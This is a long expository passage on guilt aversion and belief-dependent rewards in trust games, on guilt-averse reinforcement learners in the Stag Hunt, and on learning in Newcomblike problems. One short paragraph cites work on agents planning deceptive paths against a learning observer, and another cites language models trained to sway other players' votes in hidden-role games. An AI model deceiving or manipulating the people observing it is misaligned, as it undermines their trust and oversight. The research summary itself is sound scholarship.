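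With θ = 0.5, trust breaks down if the prediction starts between 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose it starts at 0.75 and moves a tenth of the way toward what the trustee did after each meeting. She grabs each time, and the prediction falls to 0.68, 0.61, 0.55 and then 0.49, at which point the trustor stops trusting her. Those four rounds are worth between 10.2 and 11.3 to her after subtracting guilt, which shrinks with each grab because the trustor expects less of her. Every later round is worth 5.

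This assumes that guilt depends on what the trustor expected at the start of each round. Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2019) make the same assumption in *Belief-dependent preferences and reputation*, which models a repeated trust game. They contrast it with a version in which guilt comes only at the end and depends on the total the trustor expected at the start of the game. In that version, grabbing early wouldn't reduce the guilt from grabbing later.

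The unravelling also shows how the best policy can differ from an equilibrium. If the trustor always trusts and predicts correctly, the trustee's payoff is

J(p) = 10 − (1 − p)(10θp − 4).

If he instead trusts only when p is at least 0.5, her payoff below that point is 5. With θ = 0.5, her best policy is to share half the time, which is just enough to keep his trust and earns her 10.75. But grabbing is worth 1.5 more than sharing at that prediction, so a learner that follows the direct gradient shares slightly less often, he stops trusting her, and her payoff drops to 5. She then gets no further evidence about either action, so the policy stays just below 0.5. With θ above 0.8, her best policy is to share every time, which is also an equilibrium.

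### Wrong beliefs that last

The case of θ = 1 and q = 0.45 is a self-confirming equilibrium, because the trustor never sees anything that contradicts his belief. It isn't a psychological equilibrium, because the trustee would in fact share. The outcome with no trust and q = 0 is a psychological equilibrium, because a trustee whom nobody expects to share would grab.

The two cases look the same to an outside observer, but they respond differently to an experiment. If the trustor trusts once at q = 0.45, the trustee shares. A prediction that closes a tenth of its gap to 1 then rises to 0.505, so he goes on trusting her and gets 10 a round. By his own estimate, he loses only 0.5 by experimenting. If he trusts once at q = 0.3, she grabs, and his prediction falls further. Occasional experiments therefore help only if the prediction is already above the trustee's dividing point.

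Learning is also easier if the trustor can see what the trustee would have done. Attanasi and colleagues had both players choose at the same time in each of four rounds, and told the trustor the trustee's choice even when he hadn't trusted her. Several trustors who had stopped trusting started again after seeing that their partners had chosen to share.

Reasoning might replace the missing evidence. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe forward induction, in which the trustee infers from being trusted that the trustor expects at least 5, and hence that q is at least ½. If θ is above 0.8, she then prefers to share. A trustor who foresees this should trust her, which rules out the no-trust outcome. The argument works only if the trustee's guilt depends on what she infers. If her reward instead depends on the trustor's actual belief, she still grabs when the trustor trusts her at q = 0.3.

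### Do expectations make people share?

In experiments, trustors usually face an anonymous trustee, so q is a prediction about a population whose members differ in θ. Trustees want to share if their θ is at least 0.4/q. If θ is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the fraction who want to share is 1 − 0.2/q for q above 0.2, which equals q at about 0.28 and 0.72. The lower value is the new dividing point, and the higher one is stable. A mix of sharing and grabbing is therefore compatible with guilt, and the test is whether trustees who think others expect more of them share more often.

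Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, ran this test with students in California. They used the payoffs above in dollars, except that a trustee who "shared" rolled a die that gave the trustor 12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. The trustor's expected payoff was still 10, but a trustor who got nothing couldn't tell whether the trustee had rolled. Trustees chose without knowing whether the trustor had trusted them. Afterwards, trustors guessed what percentage of trustees had rolled, and trustees guessed the average guess of the trustors who had trusted. A guess within five percentage points earned $5.

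Of 45 trustees, 20 (44 per cent) rolled. Those who rolled guessed 54 per cent on average, compared with 40 per cent for those who didn't. Trustees who rolled guessed significantly higher in all five versions of the experiment.

In one of the other versions, trustees could first send the trustor a written message. The share of trustees who rolled rose to 67 per cent, and the share of trustors who trusted rose from 56 to 74 per cent. The trustors' average guess rose from 41 to 59 per cent, as we would expect if messages moved beliefs past the point where trust pays. Promises seemed to matter most. Across the two versions with messages from trustees, 79 per cent of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of the others. Messages from trustors to trustees had no such effect.

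But people may simply dislike breaking promises, whatever the other person expects. As Battigalli and Dufwenberg recount, Vanberg separated the two motives in 2008 by sometimes giving trustees a new partner after they had made a promise. The new partner might well expect the trustee to share, even though the trustee had promised that person nothing. The results supported the explanation that people dislike breaking promises. Later studies have produced conflicting evidence about which motive is stronger.

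The California data also cast doubt on forward induction. When Charness and Dufwenberg raised the payoff without trust to 7 each, a trustor who cared only about expected money should have trusted only if he expected at least 70 per cent of trustees to roll. The 11 who trusted without receiving a message guessed 36 per cent on average. Trustees didn't infer that trustors who gave up the higher payoff expected more of them to roll. On average, they thought trusting trustors had guessed 44 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when the payoff without trust was 5.

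### The false-consensus objection

Guesses and sharing might instead be correlated because a trustee's plan shapes her guess. People tend to assume that others think and act as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A trustee who plans to share, for whatever reason, may therefore assume that most trustees will share and that trustors expect it. Guilt might play no part in her choice. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged that their design couldn't rule this out, though they cited studies of other games that concluded that beliefs drive choices.

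Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, removed the problem by asking each recipient or trustor for a guess and showing it to the partner before the partner chose. The guessers didn't know the experimenters would share their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The partner's belief about the guess therefore came from the experimenters, not from the partner's own plans.

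| Experiment | Pairs analysed | Correlation between guess and generosity |
|---|---|---|
| One person divides money with a passive recipient | 84 | −0.08 |
| Trustee chooses how much of a transfer to return | 88 | 0.09 |
| Trust game with a die, as in California | 44 | −0.07 |

In the third experiment, trustees who rolled had seen an average guess of 42 per cent, and those who didn't had seen 46 per cent. The 14-point gap found in California had disappeared, although 61 per cent of trustees rolled. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that guilt was unimportant in these experiments and that false consensus may have produced the earlier results. Their samples don't rule out a modest effect, since standard 95 per cent confidence intervals for the three correlations reach up to about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.23.

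One reply is that the secrecy may have changed how partners behaved. Partners learned that the people guessing hadn't known what would happen to their guesses. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that partners might then have wondered what else the experimenters were hiding.

Another reply is that guilt and reciprocity may cancel out, since a trustee who repays kindness is more willing to share when q is low. Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure of belief–dependent preferences in a trust game*, combine the two motives. In their game each player gets 1 without trust, sharing gives 2 each, and grabbing gives the trustee 4 and the trustor nothing. The trustee shares if

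Gq² − 2Rq + 3R − 0.51 ≥ 0,

where G measures guilt and R reciprocity. The guilt term contains q² because guilt in this model grows with the square of the shortfall. With G = 0.5 and R = 0.18, for example, she shares when q is below about 0.09 or above about 0.63. If the trustor kept trusting her, the dividing point would be 0.63, and a learner that started below it would settle on sharing 9 per cent of the time, because sharing becomes attractive again when almost nobody expects it.

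If some trustees are mainly guilt-averse and others mainly reciprocal, the average correlation could be zero even though beliefs matter to everyone. Engler, Kerschbamer and Page (2016), in *Guilt-Averse or Reciprocal?*, tested this explanation for the mixed results of earlier studies and found little evidence for it.

In their two papers, Attanasi and colleagues avoid false consensus in another way. They asked trustees to imagine that they had grabbed and could now return some of the money, and to say how much they would return for each of 11 possible guesses by the trustor, from 0 to 100 per cent. Because each trustee answered for every guess, her own plans couldn't determine which belief she was responding to. Guilt makes the amounts rise with the guess, while reciprocity makes them fall. The guilt pattern was more common in the 2025 paper, which had 320 participants. But the answers were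 hypothetical and unpaid, and seeing a list of 11 guesses may lead people to think their answers should vary.

The same participants then played the trust game for money, and trustees whose answers showed more guilt shared more often. In half the pairs, the trustor had seen the trustee's answers, and both players knew this. Trust and sharing were more common in these pairs when the answers showed strong guilt. Strongly guilt-averse trustees cooperated less when the trustor hadn't seen their answers. A fixed taste for generosity or a dislike of unequal payoffs wouldn't by itself produce this difference, because the trustee's rewards wouldn't depend on what the trustor knows. Guilt can produce it, because a trustor who knows that a trustee is prone to guilt expects more of her, which gives her more reason to share.

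## Guilt-averse reinforcement learners in the Stag Hunt

A designer can give an artificial agent a reward like the trustee's by calculating guilt and subtracting it from the agent's payoff. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to train agents this way. It uses guilt for reward shaping, which means adding a term to a learner's reward to steer what it learns.

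Their test case is the Stag Hunt. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which only the two of them together can catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. One version has these payoffs:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 40 each | Agent 0, partner 30 |
| Agent hunts hare | Agent 30, partner 0 | 20 each |

Without guilt, a player gets a higher expected reward from hunting stag than from hunting hare only if the partner hunts stag with probability above ⅔. It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Selfish learners can easily end up hunting hare because a hare hunter never gets less than 20.

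### One learning step

The agent keeps two beliefs. It assigns a probability b to its partner hunting stag, and it estimates the probability q that its partner assigns to it hunting stag. It also keeps a measure, between 0 and 1, of its confidence in predicting the partner. After each episode it goes through five steps:

1. It learns whether its own policy and its partner's were cooperative, which here means whether each hunted stag.
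2. It works out what a selfish partner would have done given q. Its confidence rises if the partner did that and falls otherwise.
3. It moves b towards the choice it predicted and q towards its own actual choice. Its confidence sets the fraction of each gap that it closes.
4. It computes the payoff φ that it thinks its partner expects, which is φ = 40bq + 30(1 − b)q + 20(1 − b)(1 − q).
5. It subtracts θ·max(φ − the partner's actual payoff, 0) from its own payoff, and uses the result to update its estimate of the chosen action's value.

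So q follows the agent's own behaviour with a lag. When the agent evaluates an action, it counts the guilt the action causes now but not the action's effect on later expectations, so learning follows the direct gradient.

Suppose θ is 200, both beliefs and the confidence start at 0.5, and both hunters hunt hare. φ starts at 22.5. The agent predicted hare correctly, so its confidence rises, say to 0.55, and both beliefs fall to 0.225. φ then drops to 19.3, below the 20 the partner got, so the agent subtracts no guilt. With the original φ, it would have subtracted 500. Unlike in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula, the agent revises the expectation before measuring the shortfall, so it leaves out some of the partner's disappointment.

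### When stag is the only equilibrium

Nguyen and colleagues argue that enough guilt leaves the Stag Hunt with a single pure equilibrium, in which both hunt stag. For this to hold, stag must be the better choice even against a partner who is certain to hunt hare. Hunting stag alone earns the agent 0 and leaves the partner with 30. Hunting hare as well earns each of them 20, less guilt of θ(φ − 20) for the agent. If φ is between 20 and 30, stag is better when

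φ > 20 + 20/θ.

If φ is above 30, switching to stag saves only 10θ in guilt, so the switch is worthwhile only if θ is above 2. At θ = 200, it is worthwhile only if φ is above 20.1. When b and q both equal p, φ is 20 − 10p + 30p², so reaching that threshold requires p to be above about 0.34.

Hunting stag can be a best response at much lower values of p, because the agent then allows for some chance that its partner hunts stag. If the partner does, hunting hare leaves the partner with nothing and gives the agent a guilt penalty of about 200 × 20 = 4,000. Even a small chance of this penalty outweighs the guaranteed 20 from hunting hare.

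| Guilt sensitivity θ | Stag is a best response when p is above | Stag is the only pure equilibrium, with φ held fixed, when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | Never |
| 1 | 0.39 | Never |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.34 |

The last column holds only while φ is fixed, but φ changes as the agents learn. If both keep hunting hare and their beliefs become correct, p falls to 0, φ settles at 20 and the guilt disappears. A hunter who then switched to stag would give up 20 without avoiding any guilt. Both hunting hare is therefore still a psychological equilibrium, however large θ is.

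Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, had already proved this for every game in which players move simultaneously and chance plays no part. In a pure equilibrium with correct beliefs, everyone gets what they expected, so nobody feels guilty. A player who deviates can't raise their own material payoff and may disappoint someone. But guilt can remove an equilibrium when players move in turn.

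Guilt lowers the dividing point in the Stag Hunt. The middle column shows the value of p at which two learners start to favour stag, if they share the same p and their expectations stay correct. At θ = 200, they move towards hare only if p starts below half a per cent, compared with two thirds without guilt. Stronger guilt therefore makes cooperation more likely, as Nguyen and colleagues claim, but doesn't guarantee it. Beliefs also matter less at this sensitivity than one would expect from the model, because a fixed fine of 4,000 for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag would put the dividing point in almost exactly the same place.

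### The matrix game and the tournament

In their first experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used the payoffs above with θ = 200 and varied each hunter's initial probability of hunting stag. The baseline was a guilt-averse agent that never updates q. After 500 steps, agents that updated q cooperated more than the baseline, especially when both started with low probabilities. They report this result as a colour map and give no overall rate of cooperation.

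The second experiment was a tournament with random pairings. Two stag hunters got 5 each and two hare hunters got 2 each. When the choices differed, the hare hunter got 4 and the stag hunter 1. Nguyen and colleagues compared guilt-averse agents with "Pavlov" agents, which become more likely to hunt stag after both players make the same choice and less likely after they differ. They measured the average common reward over the last 100 rounds, after 5,000 rounds of play. Groups of guilt-averse agents earned more than groups of Pavlov agents. In larger groups they also earned more than agents that had both beliefs but no guilt, which converged much more slowly. A single guilt-averse agent raised the common reward of a small group of Pavlov agents.

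That last result is the only one in the paper that doesn't come from learners of the same kind playing each other. Common reward is a poor measure of it. A lone stag hunter and a hare hunter together earn 5, while two hare hunters earn 4, so the group's reward would rise even if the guilt-averse agent hunted stag alone while the others hunted hare.

Guilt can produce that behaviour. In the 40, 30, 20, 0 game, suppose the partner always hunts hare and the agent knows it. Then φ = 20 + 10q, and at θ = 200 hunting hare gains the agent 20 but adds a guilt penalty of 2,000q. Once q is above 0.01, the agent prefers to hunt stag alone and get nothing in every round. A partner that was still learning could discover that joining the stag hunt yields 40 instead of 30, but a partner with a fixed habit would go on taking 30. Self-play never pairs the agent with such a partner, so self-play results can't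 show that guilt-averse learners reach mutual cooperation in general.

### The grid world and the Island

The third experiment used deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy and the value estimates. Two hunters moved around a four-by-four grid containing a moving stag and stationary hares. The payoffs were those of the first experiment divided by ten. Selfish learners failed to cooperate wherever they started, and those that started near the hares learned very early in training to hunt hare.

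Nguyen and colleagues also trained inequity-averse learners, which lose reward when they get more or less than their partner. When the hunters started near the stag, these learners did about as well as the guilt-averse ones. When the hunters started near the hares, the guilt-averse learners began cooperating sooner, and those that updated q were the quickest. But the inequity-averse learners also cooperated, and their penalty for a 3–0 split doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. So the experiment is evidence that tracking expectations speeds up cooperation, but not that cooperation requires it.

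At the end of each episode, all of the guilt-averse learners received information from the program about whether each hunter's policy had been cooperative. An episode ends as soon as either hunter reaches a hare, so a hunter that saw only the moves might not realise that its partner had been heading for the stag. It could then keep underestimating its partner's willingness to cooperate, as the trustor does with a trustee he never tests. The convergence results cover only learners that are given the information about policies.

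Even with the labels, the algorithm never compares q with what the partner actually believes. The two can differ in self-play because the published update moves b towards the predicted choice, not the observed one. Suppose both hunters start with beliefs and confidence of 0.5 and both hunt stag. Each had predicted hare, so each loses confidence, say to 0.45. Each then lowers b to 0.275, although its partner has just cooperated, and raises q to 0.725. Both now overestimate how strongly their partner expects them to cooperate. Here the error encourages cooperation, but a reward based on q needn't lead a learner to an equilibrium with correct beliefs.

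The fourth experiment, the Island, has more actions and larger rewards. On a ten-by-ten map, two agents can collect treasures worth 10 each or attack a beast that fights back and is worth 300. Nguyen and colleagues started from EDTI, an exploration method that rewards agents for influencing one another, and added the two beliefs and guilt. The agents then learned to attack the beast together sooner than with EDTI alone, where one agent found and attacked it before the other did. The additions also helped in a version with four agents, where each agent had to estimate what every other agent believed about each of the rest.

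An agent on the Island counted as cooperative if it attacked the beast at least once in the episode. The labels therefore contained a hint about which behaviour mattered. Plain EDTI had no such hint, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the hint and how much from guilt.

### Belief-dependent rewards since 2020

Reinforcement learning researchers appear to have done little further work on guilt based on a partner's disappointed expectations. In 2024, Kwiatkowska and colleagues found that computer scientists had still given psychological games very little attention. Researchers have meanwhile trained agents on several related rewards.

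*ELIGN* (2022) rewards an agent for doing what its neighbours expect. Each agent uses its own experience to learn a model of how situations develop, then applies that model from a neighbour's point of view. If the neighbour would expect the agent to head for the nearest goal, the agent gets a higher reward for going there, and the neighbour can look for another goal. As in the Stag Hunt experiments, the reward depends on the agent's own estimate of what others expect.

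Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, trained pairs of agents that move around a circle and sense only when they cross something, which could be the other agent, a "shadow" that moves with it, or a stationary object. One reward grew with how strongly each agent's movements influenced what the other did next. In one version, both agents could react only after a two-step delay, so they had to anticipate each other to keep earning this reward. Across five runs for each reward, agents that earned it spent most of their time interacting with each other, while agents rewarded only for curiosity showed no such preference. Such a reward favours whatever the partner has already learned to expect, so different pairs could settle into different habits, just as different taxi tips can sustain themselves. Fernando and colleagues say that each agent's policy is specific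 to its partner and don't expect it to work with others.

In other work, the reward depends on what an observer believes about the agent. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) builds on a framework in which this belief is about the agent's "type", such as its goal. The planner assumes that a fixed rule turns the agent's past behaviour into that belief, so the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, as it does with a predictor that averages past actions. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the observer keeps learning, and an agent that reacts only after each episode falls behind.

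Language models have been trained with rewards that are nearly belief-dependent. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on games in which some players hide their roles. In one task from the game Avalon, the other players voted on a proposed team before and after reading a message from the trained model. The reward depended on whether the second vote produced the model's target outcome and on how many votes had shifted, but not on what the other players expected the model to do. Across five models, the success rate rose by between 10.6 and 21.3 per cent during training.

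Most work on artificial guilt ties it to what the agent did instead of what others expected it to do. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) gives language-model agents a "guilt" variable that rises after unethical actions. Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* describes evolutionary simulations in which one type of player gives up points after defecting until it cooperates again, but only if its partner also gives up points for defecting. This condition protects the player from exploitation, but the guilt formula in the Stag Hunt offers no such protection. Neither penalty grows with how much someone was counting on the agent.

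Recent tests measure how commercial models behave after harming a partner, without training the models on guilt. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told four models the outcome of a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, let them apologise, and asked them to choose again. Each model played against a copy of itself. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, yet kept defecting even when the partner cooperated. In another version, models could add compensation to an apology. When only one player had defected and an apology came with compensation, both players went on to cooperate if they were copies of GPT-5.5 or of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not if they were copies of Claude Opus 4.8 or of Mistral.

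An apology is therefore weak evidence that a model will act as a guilt-averse player would. The experiment also didn't vary what the partner expected, so it can't show whether expectations affected the models' choices. Showing each model its partner's guess before the model chooses, as Ellingsen and colleagues did with people, would test this.

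## A value-based learner facing a predictor of its policy

The guilt-averse hunters calculated part of their own reward from what they thought a partner expected. A learner with an ordinary reward faces a similar problem when other people act on what they know of its policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) begins with a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way. The careful days go better, because fewer accidents outweigh longer journeys. But if the company then makes all its cars careful, drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit.

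As an invented example, let q be the probability that other drivers assign to careful driving, and suppose a careful trip earns 10 − 6q and an aggressive one earns 8 − 6q. During the experiment q is ½, so careful trips earn 7 and aggressive trips earn 5. Once every car is careful and drivers know it, q is 1 and careful trips earn only 4. If every car were aggressive and drivers knew it, q would be 0 and trips would earn 8. The experiment correctly measured that careful driving earns 2 more at any fixed q, but it couldn't show which policy earns more once drivers know it.

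### Newcomblike decision processes

An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, probabilities of moving to each next state, and a discount factor. In a Newcomblike decision process, the rewards and the transition probabilities also depend on the agent's policy π. Both are defined even for actions that π never takes, so one can ask what an agent would earn by departing from π. With a single state, the reward is the r(a, q) used so far, with q always equal to π.

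The process doesn't require anyone else to be rational. Drivers may overreact to a timid car or rely on a crude idea of how it behaves. Bell and colleagues see this as a difference from game theory, which assumes that other players choose best responses.

Most of their results assume that the process is continuous, so a small change in policy only slightly changes rewards and transitions. They argue that this is often realistic. Even a predictor with the agent's source code may have to run it many times to estimate the agent's action probabilities, and the probabilities of the possible results change smoothly with the policy.

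Some standard results for Markov decision processes don't hold here. There may be no deterministic optimal policy, as with the gift-giver. The Bellman optimality equation, which implies that an optimal policy always takes the action with the highest value, can also fail. In Newcomb's problem, the best policy takes one box for 10 even though taking two would earn 15.

### Why Q-learning misses the effect of the policy

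A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward it will get after taking action a in state s. If it then receives reward r and reaches state s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)),

where α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over actions a′. A second rule, such as softmax, turns the estimates into a policy. An ε-greedy learner instead takes the action with the highest estimate, except that it explores another action with a small probability ε.

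With one state and γ = 0, each estimate is a running average of the rewards from one action, and the learner has no estimates for policies. In Newcomb's problem, increasing the probability of one-boxing raises the reward for both actions by the same amount, so this benefit cancels out when the learner compares them. The comparison leaves only the difference between the actions' rewards at the current prediction, which is the direct gradient.

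### Strong and weak ratifiability

Bell and colleagues use the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability to describe the policies such learning can settle on. Jeffrey called a decision ratifiable if the act it selects still looks best assuming you have made that decision. For a learner, the decision is the policy and the act is the action sampled from it.

A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it gives positive probability has the highest expected return of any action, given that the agent follows that policy. It is weakly ratifiable if those actions all have the same expected return, even if some other action would do better.

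With one active player and correct predictions, strong ratifiability is the same as psychological equilibrium, since both require every action π might take to earn the highest reward available when everyone expects π. When there are several states, the requirement applies to expected returns. A policy π that is strongly ratifiable in every state is optimal in the Markov decision process we get by holding fixed the rewards and transitions that π brings about.

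A problem can have several strongly ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game against an opponent who uses the same policy. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. The strongly ratifiable policies are always choosing A, which earns 2, always choosing B, which earns 1, and choosing A with probability ⅓, which earns ⅔ on average.

### The convergence theorems

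The main theorem is that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. This requires the learner to become greedy, so that it eventually almost always takes an action whose estimated value is at or near the highest. It also requires that, if the policy converges, the estimates converge to the true values under the limiting policy.

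Suppose, for contradiction, that the limiting policy uses an action that is worse than the best one by some amount δ. Because the learner's estimates become accurate, the estimated values of the two actions eventually differ by at least δ/2. As the learner becomes greedy, its probability of taking the worse action therefore goes to zero, so the limiting policy does not use that action.

In a continuous process, Q-learning with a table of estimates meets the second assumption if it tries every action in every state infinitely often and its learning rates sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with the rates 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Exploration can become rarer over time as long as it never stops. For example, a learner with a single state can explore with probability 1/n at step n.

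Another theorem is that every continuous Newcomblike decision process has a strongly ratifiable policy. The proof uses the same fixed-point argument as for psychological equilibria, but replaces best responses to a prediction with policies that are optimal in the process frozen at π. But a learner won't necessarily reach a strongly ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which learning pushes a softmax learner away from the only one.

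Continuity matters for both theorems. *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018) describes a predictor that puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, it expects the agent not to choose. If it expects the agent to randomise at all, it puts the money in the red box. No policy is ratifiable, because an agent who always picks one box would do better with the other, and an agent who randomises would do better by always picking red.

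A learner can still converge here because exploration randomises its choices. If the predictor is perfect, the money is in the red box as long as the learner explores. The learner's value estimates approach 1,000 for red and 0 for blue, so its policy approaches always choosing red as exploration fades. An agent that followed this limiting policy exactly would get nothing.

If the learner doesn't try every action infinitely often, Bell and colleagues prove only that any policy it converges to is weakly ratifiable. This guarantee is modest because every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable. The learner may be wrong about the value of an action it no longer tries, much as the trustor in a self-confirming equilibrium may be wrong about a trustee he never tests.

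Even weak ratifiability can exclude the best policy. In another of their examples, with p for the probability of the first action, the rewards are

r₁ = 1 − 100(p − ½)² and r₂ = −100(p − ½)².

The best policy sets p at 101/200 and earns about 0.5. But the first action is always better by 1, so no mixture is weakly ratifiable. A learner that converges must converge to always taking a single action, which earns −24 or −25.

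### Newcomb's problem with continued exploration

The only strongly ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes. A learner that keeps exploring therefore cannot converge to one-boxing, even though one-boxing is the best policy. A learner that stops exploring can converge to it, for example if it starts by valuing one box at 10 and two boxes at 0 and never tries taking both. It then gets 10 every time and has no reason to change. Taking both boxes once would earn it 15 and could lead it to switch.

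The theorem doesn't cover a learner whose policy never converges, and out-of-date estimates can help such a learner. Suppose an ε-greedy learner explores 10 per cent of the time and the predictor reads its current policy. While one-boxing has the higher estimate, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 14. The learner occasionally tries two-boxing, which raises the estimate for two-boxing until the learner switches. One-boxing then earns 1 and two-boxing earns 6. Because the learner now takes both boxes most of the time, its estimate for two-boxing falls quickly while its estimate for one-boxing hardly changes. The estimate for two-boxing soon drops below the old estimate for one-boxing, and the learner switches back.

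With a small, constant learning rate, the learner's estimates for one-boxing and two-boxing both settle at about 8.8. It favours one-boxing about 83 per cent of the time and earns 8.8 on average. But if its estimates start at 1 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing, it keeps favouring two-boxing and earns only 5.5.

If exploration becomes rarer, the first of these learners can one-box almost all the time and earn nearly 10. Its policy still doesn't converge, because each experiment with two-boxing can set off another brief switch. This behavior is compatible with the conditions Bell and colleagues prove for how often a learner takes each action.

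### Death in Damascus

Death in Damascus has the same structure as the gift game. In Bell and colleagues' version, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death predicts his policy. The man gets 10 if he survives and 0 if he dies. The even mixture is again the only strongly ratifiable policy and the best one, and it earns 5 on average.

An ε-greedy learner that tries both cities infinitely often while its exploration fades cannot converge to this policy. At every step it chooses one city with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε, so any limit would have to be deterministic, and no deterministic policy is ratifiable. It keeps switching cities instead. Even if it chooses each city equally often overall, like the gift-giver who alternates, its expected reward at each step is only 20ε(1 − ε), which is 1.8 when it explores 10 per cent of the time and about 0.2 when it explores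 1 per cent.

A softmax learner can mix evenly if its estimates are equal. To test whether one finds an equilibrium, Bell and colleagues changed the rewards so that the man gets 5 instead of 0 if Death finds him in Aleppo. With p now the probability of going to Aleppo, and Death predicting it correctly,

r(Aleppo) = 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p and r(Damascus) = 10p.

The two cities are worth the same, about 6.67, when p = ⅔. The average payoff, p(10 − 5p) + 10p(1 − p) = 20p − 15p², is also highest at p = ⅔. The equilibrium is the best policy because each city is worth 10 when Death expects the man in the other one. This symmetry makes the total gradient exactly twice the direct gradient.

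The asymmetric version makes it possible to tell learning from mere randomness. At a very high temperature, a softmax learner chooses each city about half the time whatever it has learned. At a fixed temperature T, its resting point satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (10 − 15p)/T.

This gives p of about 0.55 at T = 10, 0.63 at T = 1 and 0.66 at T = 0.1. Gradually lowering T toward 0 should therefore bring p to ⅔, provided the learner doesn't get stuck on the way.

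Bell and colleagues set the temperature at step n to n raised to the power −c and varied the cooling exponent c. They simulated 20,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each c that is a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 runs for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as a success if the learner's final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. This threshold separates learners at the equilibrium, where Aleppo is worth 6.67, from learners that always go to Aleppo and get 5.

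The learner reliably reached the equilibrium when its temperature fell slowly enough. The curve relating success to the cooling exponent has a kink at 0.5. Bell and colleagues ran extra simulations around that point and concluded that the kink is real, but they don't explain it. Sampling noise is one possible cause. If the learner averages its rewards, the noise in its estimates shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−½). With an exponent above 0.5, the temperature falls faster than the noise, so random errors have a growing effect on the policy.

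Fast cooling can also trap a learner in Aleppo. If Death catches it in Damascus a few times early on, its estimate for Damascus may fall below 5. Once the temperature is low, the learner stops going there, although a visit would now earn 10. At step 100, the learner still chooses a city whose estimated value is lower by 1 with a probability of about 1.8 per cent if the exponent is 0.3, but only about 0.005 per cent if it is 0.5.

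With any exponent above zero, the learner may eventually stop trying one of the cities. If the gap between its estimates never closes, the probabilities of trying the worse-looking city add up to a finite number, so visits to that city eventually stop. Always going to Aleppo is weakly ratifiable, so this outcome is consistent with the theorem for limited exploration. A temperature proportional to 1/ln n falls slowly enough to keep the visits going, provided it is high enough relative to the gap.

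### Is ratifiability a standard of rational choice?

A learner may settle on a ratifiable policy that is not rational to have. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice must be ratifiable. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives one argument that it must. An act that stays ratifiable up to the moment of choice has the highest expected utility at that moment, given what the chooser then believes. He also shows that people who know they will maximise expected utility, and know how they would respond to anything they might learn before choosing, must already be certain they will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, such people are already certain they will take both boxes.

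One objection to ratifiability is that people who one-box end up richer. Another is that it may rule out every option or leave several. Halpern reports that the philosopher William Harper regarded cases with no ratifiable act as pathological and was content for decision theory to recommend nothing in them. Halpern disagrees, because randomising takes mental effort, and even a small penalty for that effort can leave no ratifiable act. He thinks people should choose the act that is best by their current beliefs and accept that they may regret it.

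Some philosophers instead propose ranking options by how much each beats its rivals on the assumption that the agent chooses it. Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects that this conflicts with the platitude that it is never irrational to choose an option one knows is best.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a way to reconcile the two sides over Newcomb's problem. On this view, cultivating a disposition to one-box before the prediction may be rational, even if taking both boxes is the rational act afterwards. A Q-learner evaluates only acts, so it cannot assign a value to such a disposition.

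### Agents that evaluate whole policies

Bell and colleagues note that in most earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems, the learner assigned values directly to policies. Such learners usually settle on the best policy they consider. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with caution about what the agent doesn't know.

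A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about its environment and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also leave some uncertainty without probabilities, and judges each policy by the worst case that this uncertainty allows. The agent that Aryal and colleagues built goes through a list of candidate policies, including randomised ones. For each policy it calculates

the minimum of λ·E[f] + b,

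where f is the reward. Each case in the minimum has its own probability distribution for the expectation E, its own weight λ and its own offset b. The agent follows the policy with the highest minimum.

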